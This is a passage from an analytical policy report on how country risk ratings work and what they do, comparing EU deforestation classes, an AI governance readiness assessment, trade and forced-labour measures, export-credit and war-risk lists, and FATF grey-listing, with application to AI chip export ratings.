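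The European Parliament nevertheless complained that countries had no clear path to a better class. This is too harsh about the thresholds, but the complaint is fair about timing. The FAO data came out in 2020 and then in 2025, so if a country had sharply reduced its forest loss in 2021, the Commission would not have seen the improvement for years. The resolution also criticised the Commission for using national averages, which can hide illegal clearing in one region and good protection in another. The Commission replied that the law allows but does not require it to rate parts of countries, and that the FAO data lacked regional figures.

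Some of the Parliament's requests conflict. It warned that national averages could create a false sense of security and weaken checks, but it also suggested a fourth class, "negligible risk", for countries with strong laws and little change in land use. The Parliament concluded that the Commission had exceeded its powers and called for the list's repeal. The Commission refused, saying the resolution did not specify where it had done so. The resolution was not binding, and the member states, whose approval the Commission did need, had already backed the list.

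The United States and other trading partners also objected, seeking a "no risk" category to escape the law's obligations, according to Beninca (2026), in *The EU Commission Publishes Its Report On The Simplification*. The Commission did not add one in its May 2026 review. The European Parliament relayed complaints from environmental and civil society groups in producing countries that the Commission had not consulted widely enough. The Commission pointed to more than 300 meetings about the law in 2024 with companies, member states and other governments. Such meetings are useful, but a government would probably rather see its draft class and correct the figures before publication. The method gave only borderline countries a formal consultation.

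The Commission promised a first review of the classes in 2026, using the FAO's new data. The Brussels Times' *EU expands deforestation regulation scope, but major exemptions remain* (2026) describes measures from that summer that changed the product list and the law's IT system, but not the country classes. No revised country list seems to have followed by early December, so the May 2025 list still stands.

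The law does not apply yet, because the EU has postponed it twice, by a year each time. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) gave the start date as 30 December 2026, and most very small and small producers have until 30 June 2027. The classes will therefore be based on data at least six years old when they take effect, unless the Commission replaces them in the next few weeks. Nobody can yet say whether checking 1, 3 and 9 per cent of companies reduces deforestation.

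### An AI assessment without totals

For its November 2026 assessment of AI governance readiness, the World Internet Conference had its researchers answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, using public documents such as laws, official announcements and membership lists. The answers feed into 22 indicators in six dimensions: institutions, technical safety, verification, risk monitoring, accountability and international cooperation. Each indicator receives a grade of S (the highest), A, B, C or D.

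For each indicator, the researchers wrote a set of conditions for every grade and gave the country the highest grade whose conditions it met, rather than adding up points. For laws and policies, a country with a national AI strategy and ethical principles, but no dedicated legislation or rules, gets a C. Dedicated legislation, including a bill still before parliament, raises the grade to a B. An A also requires the authorities to have investigated or acted against a specific AI product. An S requires a binding law across sectors, obligations for general-purpose models, rules on AI-generated content, a strategy and ethical principles, and a penalty or ban on a specific product.

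Under this method, a government can easily see what it lacks, and a country cannot make up for a missing law by hosting more conferences. But some of the conditions would cause problems in a binding rating. An S for laws and policies requires that the regulator has imposed a penalty, so a country whose companies all obeyed the law could not get that grade. The requirement would also give a government a reason to find someone to fine.

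The World Internet Conference does not combine the 22 grades into a country score, and says it does not judge or rank countries. It reports results for the group. Across the 24 countries, passing laws seems to have been easier than building the means to use them. Institutions received an S or A in 51 per cent of grades, against 27 per cent for accountability. Only five countries had an S or A for controlling how AI systems are deployed, which includes powers to suspend or withdraw a system.

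The *Global Index on Responsible AI* gives each country a total score, and even several documented cases of dangerous AI use by a government reduce it by no more than a tenth. A rating body that used a system of conditions, like the World Internet Conference's, could instead require that a country have no such cases to receive the top grade.

Neither product would be ready for binding use. The World Internet Conference's assessment covers 24 countries but not Malaysia or the Philippines, so the European cloud company could not use it. The Commission solved the coverage problem by putting every country in the standard class when the law entered into force, then moving those it had reason to reclassify. An AI rating could do the same, although a default class would give no information about the countries in it.

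The questions would also have to match the decision the rating is used for. The assessment leaves out military uses of AI, and none of its 130 questions covers whether customs officers can trace an imported chip, so a country could earn excellent grades even if chips are easy to smuggle out of it.

Missing evidence would also need different treatment. The researchers answer "no" when they find no evidence in their listed sources, and they warn that a country may have arrangements they did not find. That is fine for a study, but under a binding rating, a government that publishes little, or publishes in a language the researchers read poorly, could lose chip imports because they missed an existing document. A binding process would need to send each government the draft answers about it before publication and give it time to supply missing evidence. If a company's licence depended on one class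 for the whole country, the body would also have to combine the 22 grades into one.

### Choosing the weights

Combining scores usually means weighting them, and small changes in the weights can decide which country passes. Suppose the pass mark is 58 out of 100 and two invented countries are rated on their oversight of AI and the security of their data centres. Country X scores 80 for oversight and 40 for security, while Country Y scores 50 and 65. With equal weights, X passes with 60 and Y fails with 57.5. If oversight counts for 40% and security for 60%, X fails with 56 and Y passes with 59.

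| How the scores combine | X | Y | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 60 | 57.5 | X |
| Average with 40% on oversight and 60% on security | 56 | 59 | Y |
| Square root of the two scores multiplied together | 56.6 | 57.0 | Neither |

In the third method, the geometric mean, a very low score lowers the rating more than it would in an ordinary average. X's security is so weak that it loses most of the benefit of its lead in oversight. All three methods are reasonable, and nothing in the data shows which is right.

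With a weighted average, country X passes if oversight gets at least 45 per cent of the weight, and country Y passes if it gets less than about 47 per cent. An official could defend 40 or 50 per cent equally well, but in a binding rating that choice would decide which country gets the data centre.

The best remedy is probably to rate services separately from chips and model weights, using different weightings for each. If oversight counts for 80 per cent of the services rating, X scores 72 and Y scores 53. If security counts for 80 per cent of the chips rating, X scores 48 and Y scores 62. X passes only the services rating and Y passes only the chips rating, and this does not change if the weightings move by ten percentage points.

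A minimum score for each indicator would also help. If the body required at least 45 for security before a country could receive chips, X would fail however good its regulators were. Minimums make the most sense where one weakness can undo everything else. For example, even a well-run regulator cannot retrieve model weights that were stolen because security was poor.

Scoring errors can also change the result. Under equal weights, if an assessor had given X 75 for oversight instead of 80, its total would have been 57.5 and it would have failed. A body could have a panel review every country within three points of the pass mark. The Commission did much the same with its forest limits, but only for countries that had narrowly missed the low class. If an AI rating copied that rule, the panel would review Y at 57.5 but not X, which passed at 60.

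## How much force a rating can carry

The harm a wrong class does depends on what it leads people to do. The EU's deforestation classes mostly change how many companies inspectors check, while the American diversion list can stop a sale. Laws and contracts already give judgements about places five degrees of force. A list can advise buyers, trigger closer checks, create a presumption that the importer must disprove, raise a price, or ban a trade. This legal ranking is only a rough guide to the practical effect, because a presumption that nobody manages to disprove works much like a ban.

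### Advice: the EU's conflict minerals list

Since January 2021, *Regulation (EU) 2017/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) has required larger EU importers of tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold to carry out due diligence (checks on suppliers and customers before and during a deal) on minerals from conflict-affected and high-risk areas. The regulation defines these areas in words and requires the European Commission to have outside experts provide an "indicative, non-exhaustive, regularly updated list" of them.

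The Commission buys the list from a contractor. DevelopmentAid's June 2025 notice, *Indicative, non-exhaustive list of conflict affected and high-risk areas*, gave a budget of €400,000. APA Engineering, which sells compliance services, says the research institute RAND Europe compiles the list and updates it every quarter. In *Conflict Minerals*, Connors counts 208 regions in 27 countries in the first edition. Because the list names regions within countries, an importer can often buy from a quiet province of a country that has a war elsewhere.

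"Indicative" means that a place on the minerals list probably meets the legal definition, and "non-exhaustive" means that an unlisted place may meet it too. The importer's duty follows the definition, so a company that buys from an unlisted war zone cannot use the omission as a defence. A low-risk class under the deforestation law, by contrast, excuses a company from assessing risk. Errors in the minerals list therefore do less damage, but the list also gives a small importer less certainty. It is of little use to companies in other trades because it covers only countries that produce the four minerals, as the risk consultancy Maplecroft points out in *How to…identify and assess CAHRA using Country Risk Data*.

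### Closer checks: the EU's forced labour database

From 14 December 2027, the EU will ban products made with forced labour. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3015 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires the Commission to publish a database of places and products where the risk of forced labour is widespread and severe. The database may name an economic sector in a region but not a company. The consultancy Ecorys is building it for the Commission (*EU Forced Labour Risk Database under Regulation (EU) 2024/3015*).

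The Commission missed the legal deadline of 14 June 2026 for its forced labour database. The EU's forced labour website opened without the database, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission publishes Forced Labour Single Portal and guidelines* (2026). Mondaq's *A Practical Roadmap For Compliance With The EU Forced Labour Regulation* reports that it was still in development in September. In the meantime, companies can consult the US Labor Department's list, which covers 204 goods from 82 countries, according to Mondaq's *Nytt EU-forbud kan stanse salg av produkter i Norge og EU*.

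The regulation adds no due diligence duties for companies, so the closer checks fall first on the authorities. Investigators will use the database, along with complaints and a company's record, to decide which products to look into. They then ask the company what it has done about the risk, and it has 30 working days to answer. If they still have a well-founded concern, they open an investigation and must establish for themselves that forced labour took place. A ban applies only to the product concerned, and the country's other exports continue. The company can request a review whenever it has substantial new evidence, and the authority must decide within 30 working days. The company can also go to court. Countries on the American chip list have no comparable procedure.

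The burden of proof shifts if investigators cannot get information. The Commission can inspect a factory outside the EU only if the company consents and the host government does not object. If a company or public authority refuses to answer without good reason, investigators may base their decision on other verifiable facts. For forced labour imposed by a state, the Commission's guidelines accept credible reports from UN bodies, courts or researchers without proof about the particular product, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes its Guidelines on the EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026). In those cases the EU approach comes close to a presumption. This is hard on an honest company whose government refuses to cooperate, but without it a government could protect its exporters by keeping inspectors out.

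### A presumption: goods from Xinjiang

The American Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, starts from the opposite assumption. Customs officers presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, a region in western China, involved forced labour, and they refuse it entry unless the importer proves otherwise. The presumption also covers products made in other countries with Xinjiang materials, according to *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

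Few importers get their goods back. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, customs stopped roughly 7,325 shipments and released about 6.5 per cent of them, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The figures do not distinguish importers who disproved forced labour from those who showed that their goods had no link to Xinjiang, so it is unclear whether importers can rebut the presumption in practice.

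Enforcement of the same law has changed a lot. Customs stopped goods worth about $1.58 billion in 2023 and $1.40 billion in 2024, but only about $183 million in 2025, according to JD Supra's *UFLPA Enforcement*. The Trump administration had also added no companies to the law's own blacklist, while the Biden administration added 144. Importers may have moved their supply chains out of Xinjiang, which would also reduce the value of goods stopped, but CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* describes a sudden drop in April and May 2025, which looks more like a change in enforcement.

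The number of detained shipments rose while their value fell, because customs turned to cheaper items such as car parts. Holland & Knight (2026) count 17,651 detained shipments and 10,959 refusals from the start of fiscal 2025 to April 2026. The detained goods were worth $294.76 million, or about $16,700 a shipment. Electronics accounted for 61 per cent of the value, so server makers have reason to pay attention. Comparisons with earlier counts are risky, because U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2026) now counts every import transaction separately.

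### A price: export credits and war-risk insurance

Governments often help their exporters by lending to foreign buyers or insuring such loans. A group of governments that includes Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan and Korea has agreed on minimum premiums to stop members from using cheap insurance to win sales. The group follows the procedures of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but is not formally part of it, according to OECD's *Export credits*. The current rules, in OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026), took effect in January 2026.

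The group puts countries in classes from 0 to 7, and classes 1 to 7 carry minimum premiums for political risk, according to the Austrian export credit agency OeKB. The OECD's *Country risk classification* explains that a class reflects the risk that a country cannot repay its foreign debt because its government blocks transfers of money or because of events such as war and earthquakes.

Suppose the minimum premium on a $100 million loan were 2 per cent in a good class and 10 per cent in a bad one (invented figures). Wrongly putting a country in the bad class would then cost the buyer $8 million, but a profitable project could still go ahead. Because the premiums are minimums, a lender can charge more if it thinks a country's class is too favourable, but cannot charge less if it thinks the class is too harsh.

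These classes also show why a rating should be used only for its intended purpose. In June 2024 China was in class 2 and Brazil in class 4, according to the OECD's *Country Risk Classifications* (2024). A chip seller who used the classes to judge the risk of diversion would conclude that China was a safer destination than Brazil. The OECD publishes them solely for setting premiums and does not endorse any other use.

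The Joint War Committee, a private group of senior underwriters in the London insurance market, sets off a similar price rise for ships when it lists an area as having a high risk of war, piracy or terrorism. It has no legal power over any ship. Under typical war policies, however, insurers can give seven days' notice of cancellation once the committee lists an area, and can then charge extra for voyages there, according to Insurance Insider's *Sudan listed as high-risk area for marine underwriters by Joint War Committee*. The committee's circular leaves the effect on each contract to "specific negotiation".

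The committee works much faster than the public bodies that rate countries. War with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and on 3 March the Joint War Committee's *JWLA-033* (2026) added Bahrain, Djibouti, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar to the list. The Lloyd's Market Association says the committee listed Gulf countries with American bases because it now considered them Iranian targets, and that cover remained available in London. On 29 July the Joint War Committee's *JWLA-034* (2026) removed Pakistan and listed Guyana only for ships calling at offshore installations beyond its territorial waters, which is more precise than any class for a whole country.

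The committee would not qualify as a third-party body, because its members sell the insurance that costs more when they list an area. They also pay the claims if they list too few areas, which gives them a reason to be accurate that a government or consultancy lacks. Shipowners can look for a cheaper insurer, so competition may correct some mistakes. It could not correct an AI rating that every insurer had to follow.

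Governments set their own tariffs. *US tariff threats over forced labour 'unjustified', Commission says* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the European Commission rejected American threats of tariffs over forced labour. The United States has used the same argument to justify punitive tariffs on Norway. A Norwegian exporter with no forced labour in its supply chain pays the same tariff as one that has it, so the tariff gives neither a reason to keep forced labour out.

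### A ban

In 2018 US customs ordered its ports to detain all cotton from Turkmenistan, and anything made with it, because the state forced people to pick it. The order rests on the Tariff Act of 1930, which bars imports made with forced labour. It covers only one crop, and the state ran that harvest throughout the country, so the case for a country-wide ban was about as strong as such a case gets.

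Bans on narrower targets are easier to lift. Holland & Knight report that customs issued four such orders in the first half of 2026, and eased an earlier one on palm oil after deciding that the producer's forced labour problems had been fixed. A Turkmen farmer could not have got the cotton order lifted by paying his pickers properly.

### When buyers left eastern Congo

Even a mild legal requirement can have nearly the effect of a ban. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, an American law passed in 2010, required companies listed on American stock exchanges to report whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, and to investigate the source if so. Buying from Congo remained legal, but many buyers found it easier to avoid the region than to trace its minerals, and small-scale miners in eastern Congo lost much of their income.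 Dropping a whole class of customers or countries instead of assessing each one is called de-risking.

In *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (2017), Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim used records of violent incidents up to 2012 to compare areas of eastern Congo with and without the targeted mines, before and after the policy change. Looting of civilians increased, and fighting between armed groups shifted towards gold-mining areas, which the boycott hardly affected because gold is easy to smuggle. They argue that a militia that taxes a mine has an interest in keeping its miners alive and working, and turns to robbery when the mine stops paying.

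Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea's *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016) used household surveys in which mothers listed their children's births and deaths. It compared villages near the targeted mines with others, before and after the law. Its most conservative estimate was that the probability of a baby dying in its first year rose by 143 per cent near the mines. This is a relative increase measured in survey samples, not a count of deaths. The study also found signs that mothers near the mines were buying less health care.

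*More legislation, more violence?* (Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt, 2018) extended the records of violence to 2015 to see whether the harm faded. In areas with an average number of gold mines, battles were 44 per cent more frequent than before the law, looting 51 per cent and violence against civilians 28 per cent. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2024 that the disclosure rule had not reduced violence in Congo and had probably not affected it in neighbouring countries.

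Supporters of the law cited surveys by IPIS, a Belgian research institute, which suggested that by 2016 about four in five tin, tantalum and tungsten miners worked at sites without armed groups. That would be an achievement, but the surveys had no comparison group, and researchers can visit only mines they can reach safely. The figure is also compatible with the economists' results, since militias that left the tin mines may have moved to the gold mines.

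The American law's share of the damage is harder to estimate. President Joseph Kabila suspended mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, starting less than two months after the law passed, and a new rebellion broke out in the region in 2012. The studies compare places within Congo, so they control for shocks that affected all of those places equally, but not for shocks that hit the mining areas harder. The early results probably measure the combined effect of the suspension and the buyers' boycott. It is harder to blame a six-month suspension for violence that persisted until 2015.

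### The same degrees for a cloud provider

The table shows what each degree would mean for the European cloud company if it wanted to buy capacity in a badly rated country.

| Force of the rating | What the company must do | What could still stop an honest project |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Consider the rating and decide for itself | Lenders who treat the advice as a rule |
| Closer checks | Identify the site's owners and large customers, and have someone count the chips | Missing customer records |
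| Presumption | Prove that barred users will get neither the chips nor remote access | The difficulty of proving who is behind a rented account |
| Price | Pay a higher premium or leave a deposit | A thin profit margin |
| Ban | Go elsewhere | The ban itself |

Congo's experience suggests that closer checks could unintentionally drive the company out of Malaysia. If checks in Johor take months of lawyers' time and the Philippines requires none, the company may move even though nothing is wrong at the Malaysian site. A rating body could reduce this effect by requiring basic checks in every country and using the class only to decide how thorough they are. Leaving would harm people much less than it did in Congo, because data centres employ few people, whereas Congo's miners dug tin to feed their children. The risk could still move, as it did from tin to gold, if customers went to providers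 that ask fewer questions.

The fairness of a presumption depends on what evidence operators can produce. In the worked example, the invented country A has 92 clean sites and 8 that divert chips. If nine in ten clean sites can prove their case and eight in ten diverters cannot, the presumption blocks 9.2 clean sites and stops 6.4 diverters, the same as the screen in that example. But many Malaysian operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their customers, which could prevent them from producing records. If only half the clean sites could produce records, the presumption would block 46 of them to stop the same 6.4 diverters. That is about seven clean sites for each diverter, closer to the ban's 11.5 than to the screen's 1.4. A year's notice would let honest operators rewrite their contracts before the presumption took effect.

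A price could be a deposit that the company gets back if its chips are still in place. On $100 million of chips, a 20 per cent deposit held for four years would cost an honest operator about $7.2 million in lost interest at 8 per cent a year. A smuggler would lose the full $20 million, but would still profit if smuggled chips sold for 50 per cent more than their normal price. A $50 million deposit would remove that profit but raise the honest operator's cost to about $18 million. The deposit would not deter an operator that rents its chips to barred customers, because those chips stay in place.

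The main design question for a ban is how to treat existing sites. The American rule of November 2026 gave operators 90 days to get a licence to keep serving large Chinese customers. A new building takes years to earn back its cost, so a ban on new sites alone would hurt investors much less, but existing diverters could continue. Another model is the EU's forced labour procedure, in which a ban applies to one site and ends when its operator shows that the problem is fixed.

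### The OECD's guidance for AI companies

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which Petterson dates to 19 February 2026 in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, uses country risk, but only as advice. It suggests seven kinds of information for a first look at risk, including the type of user, the purpose of the system, and the geographic, social, economic and political setting in which a company deploys it. Its examples of settings include conflict zones and places with high levels of corruption or human rights abuse. It also advises companies to reassess the risk when they enter a new country. The guidance does not include a country list, so two companies could both follow it and disagree about Malaysia's risk.

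When a business partner does not provide enough information, the guidance suggests that companies consult existing assessments, including those of firms that rate AI safety. A country rating could serve the same purpose, as long as the company also kept asking the partner for information, as the guidance expects. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, welcomes the guidance's risk-based approach but is disappointed that the text fails to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. This vagueness gives companies a lot of room to overlook inconvenient risks.

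The guidance advises companies to consider avoiding or leaving places where they cannot respect human rights. It also treats ending a business relationship as a last resort, and often favors staying if there is a realistic prospect of improvement. These positions are consistent if a company distinguishes a state whose laws require abuse from a business partner that might change. If a tenant in Johor refused to name its owners, the European cloud company could press it for answers, suspend its access and finally end the contract while keeping the site.

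## What a public listing does to a country

The best-known public list of risky countries can reduce the money flowing into a country within months, even though, like the EU's minerals list, it is legally little more than advice. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, updates the list three times a year. The list is formally called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring" but is usually known as the grey list. FATF has published lists of this kind since 2000, so researchers have had time to study their effects.

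### How a country gets on and off the list

The G7 countries founded FATF in 1989. In 2021 its members were 37 countries and territories and two regional organisations (Morris, Howell and de Koker, 2021, *Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting*). More than 200 jurisdictions, most of them through nine regional bodies, have promised to follow its 40 recommendations, but FATF has no legal power over any of these jurisdictions.

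Countries evaluate one another. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes a team of about five experts from other countries who spend about ten working days on site. The full membership discusses the report at least 27 weeks later and has the final say on its wording. The report grades the country's laws against each recommendation. Since 2013, reports have also graded how well the system works in practice, on 11 outcomes.

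Poor grades lead to a review. As Morris and colleagues set out the rules in 2021, any of these results was enough:

- one of the two lowest grades on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations
- one of those grades on at least three of six key recommendations
- a "low" on at least six of the 11 outcomes
- a "low" or "moderate" on at least nine outcomes, including two lows

A member could also nominate a country because of a specific threat, whatever its grades. The country then had a year to improve, and FATF gave priority to reviewing countries with large financial sectors. If the country made too little progress, it agreed on an action plan with FATF, its leaders publicly committed to the plan, and FATF put it on the grey list. The four countries that joined the list in the first half of 2026 (Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Iraq, and Bosnia and Herzegovina) did so 17 to 20 months after their evaluation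 reports.

A country leaves FATF's grey list once it has completed nearly all of its plan and inspectors have visited to confirm the progress. In October 2026 FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, which had spent two to four years on it. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021, and all its deadlines have passed, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026).

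Each listed country can therefore see what it has to do, unlike Malaysia under the American chip rule. Kuwait has three tasks and Bosnia and Herzegovina has nine. Some tasks are vague, though. Several countries must show an increase in money-laundering prosecutions, but the published plans do not say how large, and a government could meet the target with easy cases.

A separate black list covers countries that FATF considers more dangerous, currently Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to make banks carry out extra checks on business with all three, and to impose countermeasures on Iran and North Korea. It makes no such request for countries on the grey list.

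### Why banks react

FATF states that it does not call for extra checks on grey-listed countries and that its standards do not envisage cutting off whole classes of customers. It only encourages governments to consider the list in their own risk analysis. National regulators pass this on to firms. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026) encourages firms to consider the listed countries' risks and notes that FATF has not asked for extra checks. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), American law does not require extra checks on every customer linked to a listed country either. But an American bank that holds an account for a foreign bank must consider how well the foreign bank's home country controls money laundering.

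A bank in a small country such as Vanuatu usually cannot make dollar payments abroad by itself, so it keeps an account with a large international bank, called a correspondent, which makes the payments for it. If the correspondent closes the account, the bank's customers may have trouble paying for imports or receiving money from relatives abroad.

In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse explained why a correspondent bank might do this. Banks must check risky customers more closely, and regulators fined them close to $2 billion in 2021 for failures in their controls. There is no agreed measure of a country's money-laundering risk, but a country's grey-list status is clear, and a bank can put it straight into its risk model.

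Many banks' screening systems use country categories that change only when FATF publishes a new list, according to Lagarda and Verastegui. Employees review flagged payments manually, which makes those payments slower and more expensive. If a small country's business earns the bank too little to cover this cost, the bank saves money by dropping the country, much as buyers dropped Congolese tin.

Morse said that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one each, and that for a time no banks were willing to serve Vanuatu and Nauru. The grey list is only part of the reason. Banks have been closing correspondent accounts for more than a decade, and she also blames the stricter capital rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

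### What listing costs

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that capital inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP when a country joined the gray list. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been on the list. Many other things affect capital flows, such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating, so they used a statistical method called lasso to select the most relevant of 2,842 possible control variables. They compared flows in the seven quarters around each listing with the flows those controls predicted.

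The percentage refers to quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $100 billion a year would receive about $1.9 billion less in a quarter. That is a very large fall, although one in four emerging and developing economies had a bigger one during the global financial crisis. The estimate ranged from 4.8 to 8.2 per cent, depending on how many quarters around the listing were counted. It rests on few cases, since less than 1 per cent of the observations came from periods around a listing.

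Lagarda and Verastegui, of the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect in a sample with more listings. They studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list, and some of their data ran to 2024. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or roughly $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same imaginary country.

A country's problems might drive money away without any list, so the study also looked for a sudden change at the date of publication. Inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of quarterly GDP in the quarter when FATF published the listing, whereas the decline should have been fairly smooth if money were leaving only because investors had noticed weak institutions. Repeating the test with FATF publication dates on which nothing had happened to the country nearly eliminated the effect. The study acknowledges that this check is weaker than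 one using arbitrary dates, because all of the dates came from FATF's own calendar.

Countries that left the list regained only part of the money they had lost. Banking inflows fell by about 1.25 points at listing and rose by 0.76 at delisting, and most measures recovered by 40 to 70 per cent. The paper's proposed explanation is that banks are slow to rebuild relationships because reopening an account has fixed costs. This is plausible, but the test covers only a year on either side of each date, so a fuller recovery could come later.

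One estimate puts the total annual impact of a public listing at around 1 per cent of GDP, counting both lower inflows and higher outflows. That figure appears to be one quarter's change in flows divided by a full year's output. If the change lasted a whole year, the loss would be closer to 4 per cent.

Earlier findings were more mixed. Kida and Paetzold review five studies, by Kudrle, by Farias and de Almeida, by Balakina and co-authors, by Collin and co-authors, and by Morse.

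| Study | Countries and period | Change linked to listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on bank flows |
| Farias and de Almeida | 36 in Latin America and the Caribbean (7 listed), 2000–2006 | Foreign direct investment down by 0.3–0.4 percentage points of GDP |
| Balakina and co-authors | 126 (29 listed), 2000–2015 | Higher bank outflows, no consistent effect on inflows |
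| Collin and co-authors | Countries on the SWIFT payment network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received, no consistent change in payments sent |
| Morse | 39 (10 listed), 2010–2015 | Bank inflows down by about 15–16% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the data. A sharp drop in one quarter can disappear in annual figures, and the results of a study with seven or ten listed countries depend heavily on each country. Because an evaluation takes so long, some banks cut back before publication, so a simple before-and-after comparison understates the effect. Lagarda and Verastegui cite recent work on the black list in which the estimated effect on financial flows depended on the sample of countries and the definition of a listing.

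The meaning of a listing has also changed. In a draft study for the German development agency GIZ, Morris and colleagues used annual data on 173 countries and divided the years since 2000 into three phases. Most of the negative correlations with listing were in the period from 2008 to 2015. From 2016 some were positive, including the one with stock market value. From that year the grey list contained only countries that had agreed to an action plan, and investors had learned to expect most of them to leave. Morris and colleagues warn against reading the correlations as effects, but the pattern suggests that a list does less harm when investors see it as a sign that a country is fixing a problem.

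Lagarda and Verastegui average over all the phases, so they do not show whether the cost has fallen. Their estimate is probably a better guide than the larger one, because it covers more listed countries and changed little when they varied the method. The richer countries in their sample do not explain the gap between the two estimates, since capital inflows to emerging economies alone fell by only about 2.5 per cent of quarterly GDP. The fall in advanced economies was less than half as large.

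### Does listing change the law?

The evidence here is stronger. Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries passed comprehensive laws against terrorist financing. About 20 countries had such laws in 2009, and more than 100 had them six years later. She estimates that nearly all listed countries pass one within five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries. The listed countries started out behind but overtook unlisted countries such as Germany and Brazil.

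The comparison probably overstates the list's effect slightly. FATF lists countries because their laws have gaps, and it tells them which gaps to close before they can leave. A listed government therefore had a specific reason to pass this law, while an unlisted one could spend its time on other reforms. FATF also assigns reviewers who meet with the government and help draw up the plan, and their help may have had a separate effect.

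Morse's account of how the pressure works makes the result more convincing. Banks in listed countries find it slower and more expensive to deal with foreign banks, so they ask their government for stricter regulation, something banks rarely do. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also campaigned for reform. The countries where cross-border banking was most important complied fastest, and there would be less reason to expect that pattern if FATF's advice were the only cause.

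Turkey is a less clear case, because it was slow to change its law and FATF had to threaten to suspend its membership as well as keep it on the list. The threat of suspension works only on members, and most listed countries are not members.

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse names two conditions for this kind of pressure to work. Investors must regard the listing organisation as a credible judge of government policy, and the countries it monitors must be competing for capital. A country that needs little foreign finance has less reason to care about being listed.

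A new law also doesn't guarantee that a country will stay off the list. Lebanon and Panama were both on FATF's first list in 2000. Panama was on the grey list again in 2021, and Lebanon was on it in June 2026. This is partly because FATF has raised its standards, so a country's second listing may be for a different fault.

### Does it reduce crime?

Nobody has shown that a public listing reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results concern money moving through formal channels and do not show whether laundering fell. Criminals do not report their transactions, so there is no reliable total to compare before and after a listing.

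Morse said that countries which adopt comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later have fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks. She added that this is only a correlation, since a government worried enough to pass such a law may also be hiring more police and intelligence officers.

Listing could make some crime harder to detect. If banks slow payments to a country, people may turn to informal money changers or cryptocurrency, which regulators see less of. Kida and Paetzold looked for signs of this in the part of the balance of payments that statisticians cannot explain. It rose slightly when countries joined the list, but not by enough to account for most of the missing inflows. So some money moved into less visible channels, but most of the fall in inflows was probably real.

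A country's size is a further problem. Morse pointed out that the American financial system is so large that if only 1 per cent of the money passing through it came from crime, the amount would be enormous. A small country with weak laws might handle far less dirty money in total. FATF grades a country on its laws and their results, so it may list the small country and leave the large one off. The EU's forest classes raised the same problem of rates versus total amounts.

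### Compliance on paper

Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2025 study in which Azinge-Egbiri and co-authors argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance, at a real economic cost. This might happen because a finance ministry under pressure can copy a model law in a few months but may need ten years to train enough investigators to enforce it. If the country leaves the list because it passed the law, the next evaluators find that little has changed, and the cycle starts again.

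FATF's president, Giles Thomson, gave a figure in October 2026 that partly supports this. FATF's evaluators rated 84 per cent of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* (2026). But the figure covers listed and unlisted countries together, so it cannot show that listing caused the low effectiveness. It also shows that passing a law is not enough to earn a good rating, because the evaluators noticed how little the systems achieved.

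Morse asks why Fiji, which may have little financial crime, should have to adopt the same laws as a financial centre. Investigators whom Fiji hires to satisfy FATF are not available to work on crimes that matter more to Fijians.

FATF has made several changes in response. It already sent inspectors to check that reforms were under way before it removed a country from the list. In the evaluation round that began in late 2025, it puts more weight on results, according to FATF (2026). Countries receive a list of key actions to complete within three years. In October 2026 its members agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, so that those governments can begin with the most important reforms, as The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports. Non-members have started to attend meetings as guests, though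 they do not get a vote.

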